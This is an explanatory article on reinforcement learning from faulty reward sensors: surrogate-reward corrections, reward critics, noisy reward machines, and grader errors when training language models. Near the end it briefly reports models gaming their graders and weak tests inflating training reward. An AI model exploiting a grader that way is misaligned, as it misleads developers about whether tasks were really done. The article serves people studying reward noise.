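A reported success earns more than 1 to make up for the successes the camera misses, and a reported failure earns slightly less than 0 to cancel the false alarms. Wang and colleagues call these numbers *surrogate rewards*. They adapted the idea from earlier work on training classifiers with mislabelled examples.

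With more than two reward values there is one equation for each true value. If $C$ is the reward confusion matrix, $R$ the list of true values and $\hat R$ the list of replacements, the equations say that $C\hat R = R$, so

$$\hat R = C^{-1} R.$$

This correction can fix a ranking that the sensor has reversed. The careful policy always earns 1, while the bold policy earns 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. If the sensor misreads a true 2 as a 1 half the time and makes no other errors, the bold policy's average reading is $0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$, so it looks worse than the careful one. The matrix equations leave readings of 0 and 1 unchanged but replace a reading of 2 with 3, so the corrected readings of a true 2 average $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 3 = 2$. The bold policy's average then rises to its true value of 1.2.

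If the sensor reported every 2 as a 1, true rewards of 1 and 2 would produce identical readings. The matrix would then have two identical rows and no inverse, so the method could not compute a surrogate reward.

When error rates vary from place to place, each place needs its own matrix, which Wang and colleagues allow for in an appendix. At the window bin, where the miss rate is 0.4 and the false-alarm rate is 0.05, a reading of 1 becomes 1.73, compared with 1.06 at the shaded bin. The rewards then average 0.8 at the window bin and 0.6 at the shaded bin, which are the correct values, and the robot learns to use the window bin. A single correction based on the camera's overall error rates would stretch and shift the readings from both bins in the same way, so the shaded bin would still look better.

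### What the correction costs

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent trained on surrogate rewards with *Q-learning* eventually learns the best policy. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each state. The proof assumes a finite number of states, the usual conditions on the size of the updates, and a known confusion matrix.

The agent learns more slowly than it would with a perfect sensor. Suppose the robot succeeds on half of its tries. With a perfect camera, the variance of its reward would be $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. With the faulty camera, 45% of the readings are 1, so their variance is $0.45 \times 0.55 = 0.2475$. The surrogate rewards are $1/0.7$ times as far apart as the readings, so their variance is $0.2475/0.49 = 0.505$. The robot therefore needs about twice as many tries to estimate its success rate as precisely.

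This agrees with a bound from Wang and colleagues, who show that the number of samples needed grows by a factor of at most about $1/\det(C)^2$, where $C$ is the confusion matrix. With two reward values, $\det(C) = 1 - e_+ - e_-$, so the factor here is $1/0.49$, or about 2. If the error rates were 0.5 and 0.4, it would be 100.

The bound ignores constant factors, so it gives only a rough idea of the extra data needed. A robot that succeeds on one try in ten needs 3.2 times as many tries with this camera as with a perfect one, because false alarms make up a larger share of reported successes when real successes are rare.

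The correction increases the variance without losing information. In the two-value case, it multiplies both the noise and the difference between good and bad policies by $1/0.7$. The extra samples are needed because the camera is faulty. Large rewards can still make training unstable, and when the variance is a problem, Wang and colleagues suggest using a weighted average of the reading and the surrogate reward, which brings back some of the bias.

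### Estimating the error rates

Designers often don't know the confusion matrix, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by majority vote. The agent stores its readings for each state and action, treats the most common one as the true reward, and counts how often the readings differ from it.

Suppose the robot repeats three kinds of placement 100 times each, and the camera reports 78, 82 and 10 successes. The majority vote labels the first two kinds as successes and the third as a failure. By these labels, the camera missed 40 of the 200 successes and reported 10 of the 100 failures as successes, so the estimates are $e_+ = 0.2$ and $e_- = 0.1$.

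Correcting rewards by majority vote works only if the true reward is the same every time and the camera is right more often than wrong. If the camera flips 70% of outcomes, the majority vote picks the wrong value for every placement and estimates a flip rate of 30%. The correction then gives true successes an average reward of 0 and true failures an average reward of 1. Designers who knew the real rate could invert the matrix and recover the right rewards, because a camera that is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that is wrong 30% of the time.

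Too few repetitions are also a problem because they make the correction too weak. With three readings per placement and a true flip rate of 30%, the majority is wrong about 22% of the time. The agent counts the minority readings as errors even then, so its estimated flip rate averages 21% instead of 30%. An agent that sees camera images may never see exactly the same state twice, so for video games Wang and colleagues treated each batch of 32 adjacent images as one state. This works only if the reward is much the same throughout the batch.

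For the tank, a majority vote would treat the biased value $T + b$ as the true temperature, so it would not reveal the thermometer's bias.

### Experiments with surrogate rewards

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated control tasks and seven Atari video games. They describe the amount of noise by a weight $\omega$, which their appendix defines through

$$C = (1 - \omega)\,I + \omega\,N,$$

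where $I$ is the confusion matrix of a perfect sensor and $N$ is a matrix of errors. In the symmetric version with two reward values, $N$ swaps the two. A weight of 0.7 then means that 70% of the readings are wrong, and a weight of 0.5 would leave no information in them.

In *CartPole*, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and the true reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed. The faulty sensor sometimes reports −1 instead. At a weight of 0.7, the average reading is $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ per step, so dropping the pole quickly maximizes the total reading. A deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate long-term rewards, scored 17 without correction and 186 with surrogate rewards based on the known matrix.

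The table gives average scores for ordinary Q-learning on CartPole and for PPO, a widely used training algorithm, on the Atari game *Seaquest*.

| Task and noise weight | No correction | Matrix known | Matrix estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 0.1 | 170.0 | 165.8 | 181.9 |
| CartPole, 0.3 | 134.9 | 149.3 | 161.1 |
| CartPole, 0.7 | 56.6 | 177.6 | 172.1 |
| Seaquest, 0.1 | 849.2 | 1610.6 | 2333.9 |
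| Seaquest, 0.3 | 408.7 | 727.8 | 262.4 |
| Seaquest, 0.7 | 0.0 | 492.5 | 328.5 |

Correction helped most when the noise was severe. In *Seaquest* at a weight of 0.3, however, correcting with an estimated matrix did worse than not correcting. In *Alien* at a weight of 0.1, correcting with the known matrix slightly lowered the score, from 1835 to 1737.

Most of these scores are averages over three training runs with different random starting points (*seeds*), so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also found that surrogate rewards sometimes led to better results than the true rewards. They suggest that the added noise encourages exploration, but with so few runs, chance is an equally plausible explanation.

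Their main Atari result, an 80.8% improvement at a weight of 0.3 with an estimated matrix, should also be interpreted with care. It matches the increase in the *sum* of the scores on five games, so games with high scores count for more. About 70% of the gain came from one game, *Carnival*.

The results with estimated matrices at a weight of 0.7 are puzzling. Most CartPole readings are wrong at that weight, so a majority vote should pick −1 as the true reward, and the agent should learn to drop the pole. But agents with estimated matrices did about as well as those with known ones. Wang and colleagues don't explain why, so these results are weak evidence that majority voting works when most readings are wrong.

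A further CartPole experiment confirms that noise and bias need different treatment. At a weight of 0.7, the deep Q-network scored only 16 when each reading was replaced with an average of many readings, 189 with surrogate rewards based on an estimated matrix, and 196 with both. Averaging reduces the scatter of the readings but leaves their mean at −0.4, which is the wrong reward.

A later comparison with many more runs was less favourable to surrogate rewards. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tested them with 50 seeds per setting, alongside their own method. On a version of CartPole with longer episodes, at a weight of 0.1, the average score was 394 without correction, 340 with an estimated matrix and 264 with the known matrix. Both kinds of correction helped at weights of 0.2 and 0.3.

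The results on simulated walking robots depended heavily on the robot. With half of the readings wrong and six possible reward levels, using the known matrix raised the score of *Hopper*, a one-legged robot, from 1732 to 2746, but lowered the score of *HalfCheetah*, a two-legged runner, from 821 to 291. Chen, Zhu and Perrault offer two possible reasons. One is that the results depend on how the designers scale the surrogate rewards, and nobody can tune the scale without access to the true rewards. The other is that the surrogate reward uses only the current reading, not earlier readings in similar states.

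### Predicting the reward from the situation

An agent can use those earlier readings to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts the reward from the state and action. The agent then learns from the prediction instead of the latest reading.

Chen, Zhu and Perrault describe an early version, the *reward estimator*, which Romoff and co-authors proposed in 2018. It trains a neural network to predict the readings with the smallest average squared error. The mean minimises this error, so with enough data the network learns the average reading $m(s,a)$ for each state and action. For the tank, it would replace readings that scatter by 0.2 around their average with a steady prediction. Because the network generalises between similar states, it doesn't need many readings from exactly the same state.

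The estimator reduces variance but leaves the average reading unchanged, so it can't correct an error in that average. In the two-bin example, it would learn 0.49 for the window and 0.61 for the shade, and the robot would still prefer the worse bin. The estimator is suitable when the average readings already rank policies correctly.

Chen, Zhu and Perrault predict the most common reading instead of the mean. Their *distributional reward critic* divides the range of rewards into intervals and trains a neural network to predict the probability that a reading falls in each. It then corrects a reading as follows:

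1. Find the interval $\tilde y$ that contains the reading $\tilde r$.
2. Ask the network for the most probable interval, $\hat y$, in this state and for this action.
3. Move the reading by the number of intervals between them, so that $\hat r = \tilde r + \ell\,(\hat y - \tilde y)$, where $\ell$ is the width of an interval.

In the earlier example with intervals of 0.2, a sensor error shifted a true reward of 1.95 down by one interval, to 1.75. If most readings for that state and action fall between 1.8 and 2, the critic moves the reading up by one interval and recovers 1.95. The recovery is exact when errors shift the reward by whole intervals, as the method assumes, and approximate otherwise.

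The method also assumes that the most common reading for each state and action lies in the same interval as the true reward. Under this assumption, it needs no estimate of the error rates. A camera that misses 40% of successes at one bin and 5% at another satisfies the assumption at both, as long as its false-alarm rates are below 50%. The tank's thermometer violates the assumption if its bias moves the readings into another interval, because the biased readings are then the most common. If the intervals were wide enough to keep the biased readings in the same interval as the true reward, the critic would not correct the bias.

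The assumption also requires the true reward to be fixed once the network knows its inputs. If the robot's success is partly a matter of chance, and the network sees only which bin the robot chose, the most common reading can be badly misleading:

| | Window | Shade |
|---|---|---|
| True average reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average reading, which the reward estimator learns | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Average surrogate reward, with each bin's own error rates | 0.8 | 0.6 |
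| Most common reading | 0 | 1 |

Just over half of the window readings are 0, so the critic would treat every placement there as a failure and every placement in the shade as a success. Even a perfect camera would not solve the problem, because most readings at both bins would then be 1. The critic would do much better if the network also received the part's landing position as input. The network could then learn that most readings are 1 after a good placement and 0 after a bad one. Chen, Zhu and Perrault give the network the next state as well as the current state and action in their experiments.

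### Choosing the loss and the intervals

Classifiers usually learn by minimising *cross-entropy*, which penalises the network for giving a low probability to what actually occurred. Cross-entropy treats all wrong intervals alike, although predicting a neighbouring interval is a much smaller mistake than predicting one at the other end of the range. Chen, Zhu and Perrault therefore multiply it by

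$$1 + \frac{|\hat y - \tilde y|}{n - 1},$$

where $n$ is the number of intervals. This *ordinal* loss gives a reading a weight of 1 when it falls in the predicted interval and a weight of 2 when it falls at the opposite end.

The change raised the average score on HalfCheetah from 852 to 2127. Early in training the robot receives mostly low rewards, and Chen, Zhu and Perrault suggest that a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy learns to predict the common interval and misses the rare good results, which the robot needs to learn from. The extra weight increases the influence of readings far from the network's usual prediction.

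The designers must also choose the number of intervals. If the intervals don't match the size of the shifts the sensor produces, the correction moves readings by the wrong amount. Very narrow intervals reduce the mismatch but leave too few readings in each for the network to learn from.

When the right number of intervals is unknown, a more general version of the critic trains several networks with different numbers of intervals and compares their losses. Dividing readings more finely makes them harder to predict, so the lowest possible loss rises at first. Chen, Zhu and Perrault prove that it stops rising once the number of intervals reaches the number that describes the sensor's errors. After each round of training, the algorithm finds where the loss levels off and votes for that number. It uses the network with the most votes, giving recent votes more weight.

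The general version also estimates the range of rewards from the readings in the last 20 rounds of training, after discarding the highest and lowest 1%. Rewards rise as the robot improves, so older readings give a poor estimate of the current range. In HalfCheetah with accurate rewards, keeping all the old readings lowered the average score from 2698 to 1668.

### How well the critic worked

Chen, Zhu and Perrault's main experiment had 48 settings, combining four simulated robots, three numbers of intervals and four noise levels. They ran each setting with 50 seeds and counted a method as tied if it reached 95% of the best score. The critic that knew the intervals won or tied in 44 settings, while the reward estimator, the best of the other methods, did so in 11. When they compared only methods that had no information about the noise, the general version won or tied in 44 settings and the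 estimator in 12.

Scores differed most when the noise was severe. In HalfCheetah with 16 intervals and 70% of readings moved to a wrong interval, the general version scored 2054. Plain PPO, the reward estimator and surrogate rewards with a known matrix all scored below 200.

These results are good evidence that the method works on the kind of error it assumes, since the experimenters generated the noise by shifting readings between intervals. Results were much worse with only six intervals. At the same noise level, average scores on HalfCheetah were then 540 for the general version and −3 for the version that knew the intervals. With fewer intervals, the wrong readings are less evenly spread, so one wrong interval can receive nearly as many readings as the correct one, or more.

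Chen, Zhu and Perrault also tested three kinds of continuous noise that don't follow the interval structure, including zero-mean Gaussian noise. They averaged the results over noise levels, which left 12 combinations of robot and noise type. The general version won or tied in 10 and the reward estimator in 7. Under Gaussian noise, plain PPO did about as well as either method on most robots. Reward models seem most useful when errors are biased, and less useful when the agent's ordinary learning would average them out.

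### Rewards triggered by detected events

The methods so far correct one reading at a time. Some tasks give a reward only after several events happen in the right order, so an early detection error can affect every later reward. *Reward machines*, mentioned earlier, describe such tasks.

A reward machine consists of a finite set of states that record progress, rules for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward for each move. For the task of fetching a key and then opening a door, the states might be "no key", "has key" and "finished". Detecting the key moves the machine from "no key" to "has key" with a reward of 0, and detecting the open door then moves it to "finished" with a reward of 1. The reward depends on the agent's history, since opening the door earns nothing without the key. But an agent that knows both the environment's state and the machine's state has all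 the information the reward depends on.

Suppose the key detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% at each step, and its errors are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is then $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. A single false alarm moves the machine to "has key", and no rule moves it back. A robot that relies on the machine would then go to the door without the key.

Single detections of rare events are often wrong even when the detector is very accurate. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of an agent looking for coffee in an office of 108 grid squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The detector is 99% accurate, both when there is coffee and when there isn't. If the agent is equally likely to be on any square, a detection means coffee with a probability of

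$$\frac{0.99 \times 2}{0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 106} = 0.65.$$

An agent can keep a *belief*, a probability for each state of the reward machine, instead of deciding after each detection whether the event has happened. If the agent's belief that it has coffee is 0.65, it can compare going straight to the office with checking again first.

How much a second check helps depends on whether the detector's errors are noise or bias. If the errors are independent noise, a second detection on the same square raises the probability of coffee from 0.65 to 0.995. But if something on that square always triggers a false alarm, such as a brown mug, the second detection adds nothing.

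### Keeping track of linked errors

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an agent ignores this difference. In one example, a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. It has only a probability that the metal in each square is gold.

One comparison covers three ways to track a robot's progress. The simplest treats a find as gold whenever the probability of gold is at least 50%. A nearby square contains pyrite but has a 60% probability of gold, so the robot often digs there and goes straight to the depot without any gold.

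The next method keeps a belief, but treats every dig as an independent chance of finding gold. If $b$ is the current belief that the robot has gold and $p$ is the probability for the square, the updated belief is

$$b' = b + (1 - b)\,p.$$

On a square with $p = 0.3$, the belief is 0.3 after one dig, $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.51$ after two, and 0.97 after ten. But the square either contains gold or doesn't, so the belief should stay at 0.3 however often the robot digs. The trained robot dug at the same square repeatedly, which raised its belief without making the square any more likely to contain gold.

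The third method accounts for the links between detections. In the gold example, it updates the belief only the first time the robot digs on each square, so the robot learns to dig on several squares before going to the depot. In larger problems nobody can list all the links by hand, so Li and colleagues train a neural network to predict the reward machine's state directly from the history of observations.

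The researchers tested the methods in the gold task and three more complex simulations, with eight runs each. In one simulation, a car with only a forward-facing camera had to collect a package and return without running a red light. With the simplest method, the car often drove through the junction in reverse. The light was then out of the camera's view, so the detector signalled no violation and the machine recorded none.

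In another simulation, a robot had to make sure three kitchen chores were done, some of which might have been done before it arrived. When it used the method that treats detections as independent, it often stayed in the hall without looking into the kitchen. The method counted each moment of waiting as another small chance that the chores were done, so the robot's belief that they were done rose towards certainty.

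The method that accounts for links performed well in all four tasks, nearly as well as an agent that was always told which events had happened. A neural network with memory but no reward machine made little progress on any of them. The other two methods did well in some tasks, where their simplifications were reasonable.

These experiments have limited relevance to faulty training rewards because Li and colleagues assume that the agent receives the *true* rewards throughout training. The imperfect detectors affect only its estimate of how far the task has progressed. In every task except the gold one, they also trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes in which the true events and machine states were known. This setup is realistic if the designers can train in a simulator or pay for careful labelling, but it doesn't help an agent whose only source of reward is the faulty detector.

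### Learning the reward machine as well

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* considers a harder problem, in which the agent isn't given the reward machine and must learn it from noisy detections. Its method uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each event at each step of an episode. It then generates several possible histories by randomly choosing whether each event happened, according to these probabilities. If the probability of coffee at some step is 0.65, about 65% of the histories include coffee at that step.

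A logic-learning program then looks for a reward machine that explains these histories. It penalizes each candidate for its complexity and for every history the machine fails to explain. The program can therefore ignore a few unlikely histories if that makes the machine simpler. An ordinary learner would have to explain every false alarm, which could add unnecessary steps to the machine.

The method may also ignore rare events that really happened. As the agent improves, it tends to repeat one successful route, so other valid routes become rare in its data. To avoid losing them, the method generates extra example histories from the current machine and includes them when it learns the next one. It learns a new machine whenever the agent completes an episode that the current one doesn't seem to explain. It also uses the agent's belief about its progress to provide extra rewards along the way.

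In tests with several kinds of detection noise, agents that learned their own machines did about as well as agents with machines written by hand, and better than neural networks with memory alone. The method does not need labels for individual events, so it applies more widely than the approach of Li and colleagues. But it samples the events at each step independently, so a detector that always errs in the same place could produce the same false event in many histories. The learner might then treat that event as a real part of the task.

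It also assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode ends and whether it succeeded. A human supervisor may be able to provide this information. If the agent also relies on the faulty detector to determine success, it has no reliable outcomes for testing its reward machine.

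## Software graders as reward sensors

Developers now train language models by having them answer questions and rewarding the answers that a program or a second model marks as correct. This is usually called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with a reference answer. For a programming task, it runs the submitted code on a set of tests. *From Exploration to Exploitation* (2025) notes that researchers have extended the method to finding items on a computer screen and to multi-step search. Where no simple check exists, another language model can judge the answer.

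Such a grader resembles the camera that checks the robot's placements. Cai and colleagues and *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* both treat the grader as a noisy binary sensor with a miss rate $e_+$ and a false-alarm rate $e_-$, which this literature calls the false-negative and false-positive rates. Both correct for the errors with versions of the surrogate reward.

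### What labelled cases reveal

Designers can calibrate a grader on answers already labelled, much as they calibrate a thermometer at a known temperature. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors and lists many such measurements. On the MATH-500 maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Therefore, $J = 1 - e_+ - e_-$ is about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge.

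Rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. One reward model was an exception, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. Error rates also depend on how a grader is configured. Four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all of which were mathematically identical to the reference.

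In one audit, 38.5% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Cai and colleagues cite a figure of 38% from this work as a false-negative rate, but that term means the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, 38.5% corresponds to a false-negative rate of about 16% when the model solves 80% of the problems and about 63% when it solves half.

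### Where the comparison with a thermometer strains

A rule-based checker gives the same verdict every time it receives the same answer, unlike a thermometer, whose noise changes from reading to reading. The checker's error rate is an average over different answers, so running the check again on the same answer doesn't correct a wrong verdict. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, make a similar point in objecting to experiments that flip rewards at random.

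The error rate is an average over the model's answers, so it changes when those answers change. Suppose a checker accepts correct decimals but rejects correct fractions, and a model writes half of its correct answers as fractions. The miss rate is 50%. Because training rewards only the decimals, the model gradually stops writing fractions, and the miss rate falls towards zero even though the checker is the same. The tank's thermometer, in contrast, has the same bias before and after the agent's training.

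Error rates can also get worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge, working without reference answers, that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Its false-alarm rate rose from 32% to 83%, so $J$ could be at most 0.17 for the strong model, whatever the miss rate. The same judge missed 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. These figures come from outside reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has yet shown directly how much a grader with reference answers deteriorates during training. (The next section covers how strong optimisation selects a sensor's errors.)

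Judges share faults, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their faults were independent. Gupta and Joshi report an estimate that nine leading models used as judges are worth about two independent votes.

### A visual judge for computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates a desktop by clicking, typing and scrolling. Desktop programs rarely report whether a task is complete, so the June 2026 computer-use study used Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that processes images and text, as a judge. The judge receives the instruction and a screenshot of the final screen, and returns 1 if the task looks complete and 0 if it doesn't.

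The researchers wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on each of macOS, Windows and Linux, 7,560 in total. They used two-thirds of these, along with tasks from three other collections, to train UI-TARS, an existing agent. They kept the rest to measure the judge's error rates against the true outcomes.

On Linux the judge was poor. It missed about 52% of completed tasks, passed about 25% of failed ones and gave the right verdict on only 61% of all tasks. The study corrects each verdict $\tilde r$ with

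$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_-}{D},$$

which is the surrogate reward for two values written on one line, with $D$ as another name for $J$. The correction requires $D > 0$, which means that the judge must pass completed tasks more often than failed ones.

On Linux, $D$ is about 0.23, so a pass gets a reward of 3.3 and a fail gets −1.1. With 840 Linux tasks in the calibration set, sampling error alone means $D$ could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.29, and the correct gap between the two rewards could be from 3.5 to 6.1.

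The table gives the share of tasks completed on three benchmarks. The researchers trained either one agent for all three operating systems or a separate agent for each.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdicts, one agent | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected verdicts, one agent | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
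| Raw verdicts, separate agents | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdicts, separate agents | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

With separate agents, training on corrected verdicts raised the success rate by an average of 12.6 percentage points compared with no further training, and by 5.1 points compared with training on raw verdicts. With one agent, the correction added only about 1.6 points. The study reports no error bars or repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

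It's also unclear why the correction helped. The study assumes one pair of error rates for each agent, and each episode has a single reward at the end. Under these conditions, the raw verdicts already rank policies correctly, apart from a possible effect of discounting. According to the study, the correction's rescaling and shift have no effect on average with this type of training method, though the scale of the rewards can affect stability. The extra 5.1 points may therefore come from more effective training settings rather than from removing a bias. On OSWorld, the correction added only 1.4 points, although the judge was right on just 61% of the Linux calibration tasks.

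### Correcting a grader in language-model training

Cai and colleagues faced a more extreme form of the same issue. They use a common training algorithm called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, GRPO turns readings of 1, 1, 0 and 0 into 1, 1, −1 and −1. With $e_+ = 0.2$ and $e_- = 0.1$, the correction changes the readings of 1 to 1.286 and the readings of 0 to −0.143, but GRPO turns these surrogate rewards into 1, 1, −1 and −1 as well. Because the normalisation cancels the correction, Cai and colleagues apply the correction at a point where this can't happen.

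They also propose a *forward correction* that needs only the miss rate. It gives an accepted answer a weight of $e_+$ and a rejected one a weight of $e_+ - 1$. At the same error rates, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8, and their averages are

$$\text{correct answer:}\quad 0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0,$$

$$\text{wrong answer:}\quad 0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7.$$

On average, training then penalizes wrong answers and neither rewards nor penalizes correct ones, which raises the share of correct answers. The method never divides by $J$, so it doesn't produce very large rewards when $J$ is small.

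To estimate the miss rate during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model. Suppose the checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and the small model overturns 10 of a sample of 40 rejections. This suggests that about 100 of the 400 rejected answers were correct, so the checker rejected an estimated $100/700$, or 14%, of the correct answers. The estimate can follow changes in the answers of the model being trained, but it assumes that every accepted answer is correct and that the small model's verdicts are right.

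Combining this estimate with the forward correction raised four language models' average scores on six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. Using a language-model judge as the only source of reward lowered the average by 1.2 to 11.5 points compared with the checker. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 8.7 after training with the judge, compared with 12.6 without training. Restoring the reward for overturned rejections, without the forward correction, did worse than the uncorrected checker for three of the four models, possibly because the small model also overturned some correct rejections.

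In a harder test, the grader's miss rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and its false-alarm rate was 20%. The average score fell from 20.3 before training to 17.6 after uncorrected training, but rose to 31.2 and 31.9 with the two corrections. These gains are surprising because the corrections assume the same error rates for every format.

When error rates are constant, both corrections only rescale the reading and subtract a fixed amount, as in the computer-use study. Egashira, Vero and colleagues therefore describe the correction as "effectively a change in learning rate" in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). The experiments show that corrected training worked better, but are weaker evidence that it did so by removing the grader's errors.

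### How much error training tolerates

Published results seem to conflict on how well training tolerates grader errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write Python programs and flipped some of the test results. Zhu and Kang gave the checker wrong reference answers and found that this did substantial damage. Egashira and colleagues compared random errors with *systematic* ones, which depend on the content of the question or answer. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and co-authors flipped the rewards for a fraction of the questions.

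| Experiment | Model and task | Type of error | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, programming | Random, shared by all answers in a group | 20% | Within 1 point of clean training |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, programming | Random, shared by all answers in a group | 30% | 2.0 points lower |
| Lv and co-authors | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Rewards flipped by question | 40% | 72.0%, against 75.9% for clean training |
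| Lv and co-authors | Llama-3.1-8B, maths | Rewards flipped by question | 30% | Collapse |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | Wrong reference answers written by a model | 100% | 8–10% lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Five models, database queries | Human errors in reference answers | 62% | 5–12% lower |
| Egashira and colleagues | Two models, arithmetic | Random misses or false alarms | 20% and 50% | Slower, with a similar final score |
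| Egashira and colleagues | Two models, arithmetic | Systematic false alarms | Can start very low | Plateau or collapse |

The type of error explains much of the disagreement. When Plesner and colleagues flip every test result in a group, the ranking of the answers reverses, so the update points in the opposite direction. If this happens with probability $p$, the average update is $1 - 2p$ times the clean one, ignoring some details of the algorithm. At $p = 0.2$, it is 60% as large but still points the right way. The flips are also redrawn each time a question comes up, so the correct grades outweigh the wrong ones over time. In a small number of runs, flipping all the results of individual answers did more damage, even at 10%. The best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for flipping whole groups and 0.900 for clean training.

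A wrong reference answer is wrong every time the question comes up, so it acts more like a bias. The checker rejects every correct answer to that question and accepts a particular wrong one. On that question $J$ is negative, even if the average over the whole dataset is well above zero, so a correction based on the average can't fix the problem. When Zhu and Kang made half of the reference answers wrong, several methods meant to improve training, including the forward correction, did about as well as plain GRPO and over 3% worse than training on clean data.

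Zhu and Kang also found that an earlier experiment had overstated how well models learn from wrong answers. At least 16% of its supposedly wrong reference answers were correct.

The effect of noise also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped ($J = 0.4$), although the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts only slower learning at that value. Some Qwen models improve even when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. A Qwen model's progress under heavy noise is therefore weak evidence that it learned from the reward, and 44 of the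 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used Qwen.

Even for random noise, these results give only a rough idea of how much noise training can tolerate. Plesner and colleagues used only 90 validation problems, and at 20% noise their 95% interval runs from 2.9 points below clean training to 1.8 points above it. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, independent random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi note that this experiment omitted a standard limit on the size of each update, and that restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

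### Why false alarms and misses do different harm

Two graders with the same $J$ can teach a model at different speeds. Rad and colleagues show that, after GRPO's normalisation, the average gap between the scores of correct and wrong answers is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the readings. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions correctly and $J = 0.3$:

- With a miss rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the grader accepts 13% of answers. Then $\sigma = 0.34$ and the gap is 0.89.
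- With a miss rate of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.6, the grader accepts 63% of answers. Then $\sigma = 0.48$ and the gap is 0.62.

False alarms are worse here because most answers are wrong, which leaves more chances for them to occur. If the model answered 90% of questions correctly, the two gaps would swap and misses would slow learning more. Gupta and Joshi report that in the programming experiments of Rad and colleagues, accuracy at $J = 0.3$ was 16.0% when most errors were misses and 14.6% when most were false alarms, compared with 20.8% with accurate grades.

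The difference is larger for systematic errors. A model can avoid some systematic misses by giving correct answers in another form, as with the decimals and fractions. Egashira and colleagues found that these misses delayed learning but led to a similar final score. Misses are more serious when the grader accepts no form of the correct answer. Gupta and Joshi report that misses covering a whole subject area stopped progress early.

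Systematic false alarms can remove the training signal a model needs to improve. In one of the arithmetic experiments, the checker accepted any answer within a fixed relative error of the correct one. By about step 50, nearly every answer passed. GRPO gives every answer in a group a score of zero when they all get the same reading, so the model stopped improving while many of its answers were only approximately right.

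The pattern of false alarms can matter more than their number. Egashira and colleagues found that errors distributed unevenly around the correct answer could cause a collapse, while symmetric errors caused only a plateau, even at a higher rate. A likely reason is that a one-sided tolerance pulls answers away from the correct value, just as a biased thermometer shifts a controlled temperature away from its target. But some systematic false alarms do little harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which weak tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems.

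Plesner and colleagues also trained a model with each of two language-model judges. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both judges recognised over 90% of the correct results, but a smaller share of the results the smaller judge accepted were correct. This is consistent with false alarms doing more harm. However, there was only one run per judge, and the share also depends on how good the trained model is.

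### Task success and safety outcomes

None of these training experiments measured whether the trained model behaved safely. They report accuracy, reward or the share of tasks completed. The outcomes Gupta and Joshi tabulate across the wider literature are accuracy, reward and how often models gamed their graders. A higher task score doesn't show that a model behaved safely, because a grader that scores results may have no information about harm.

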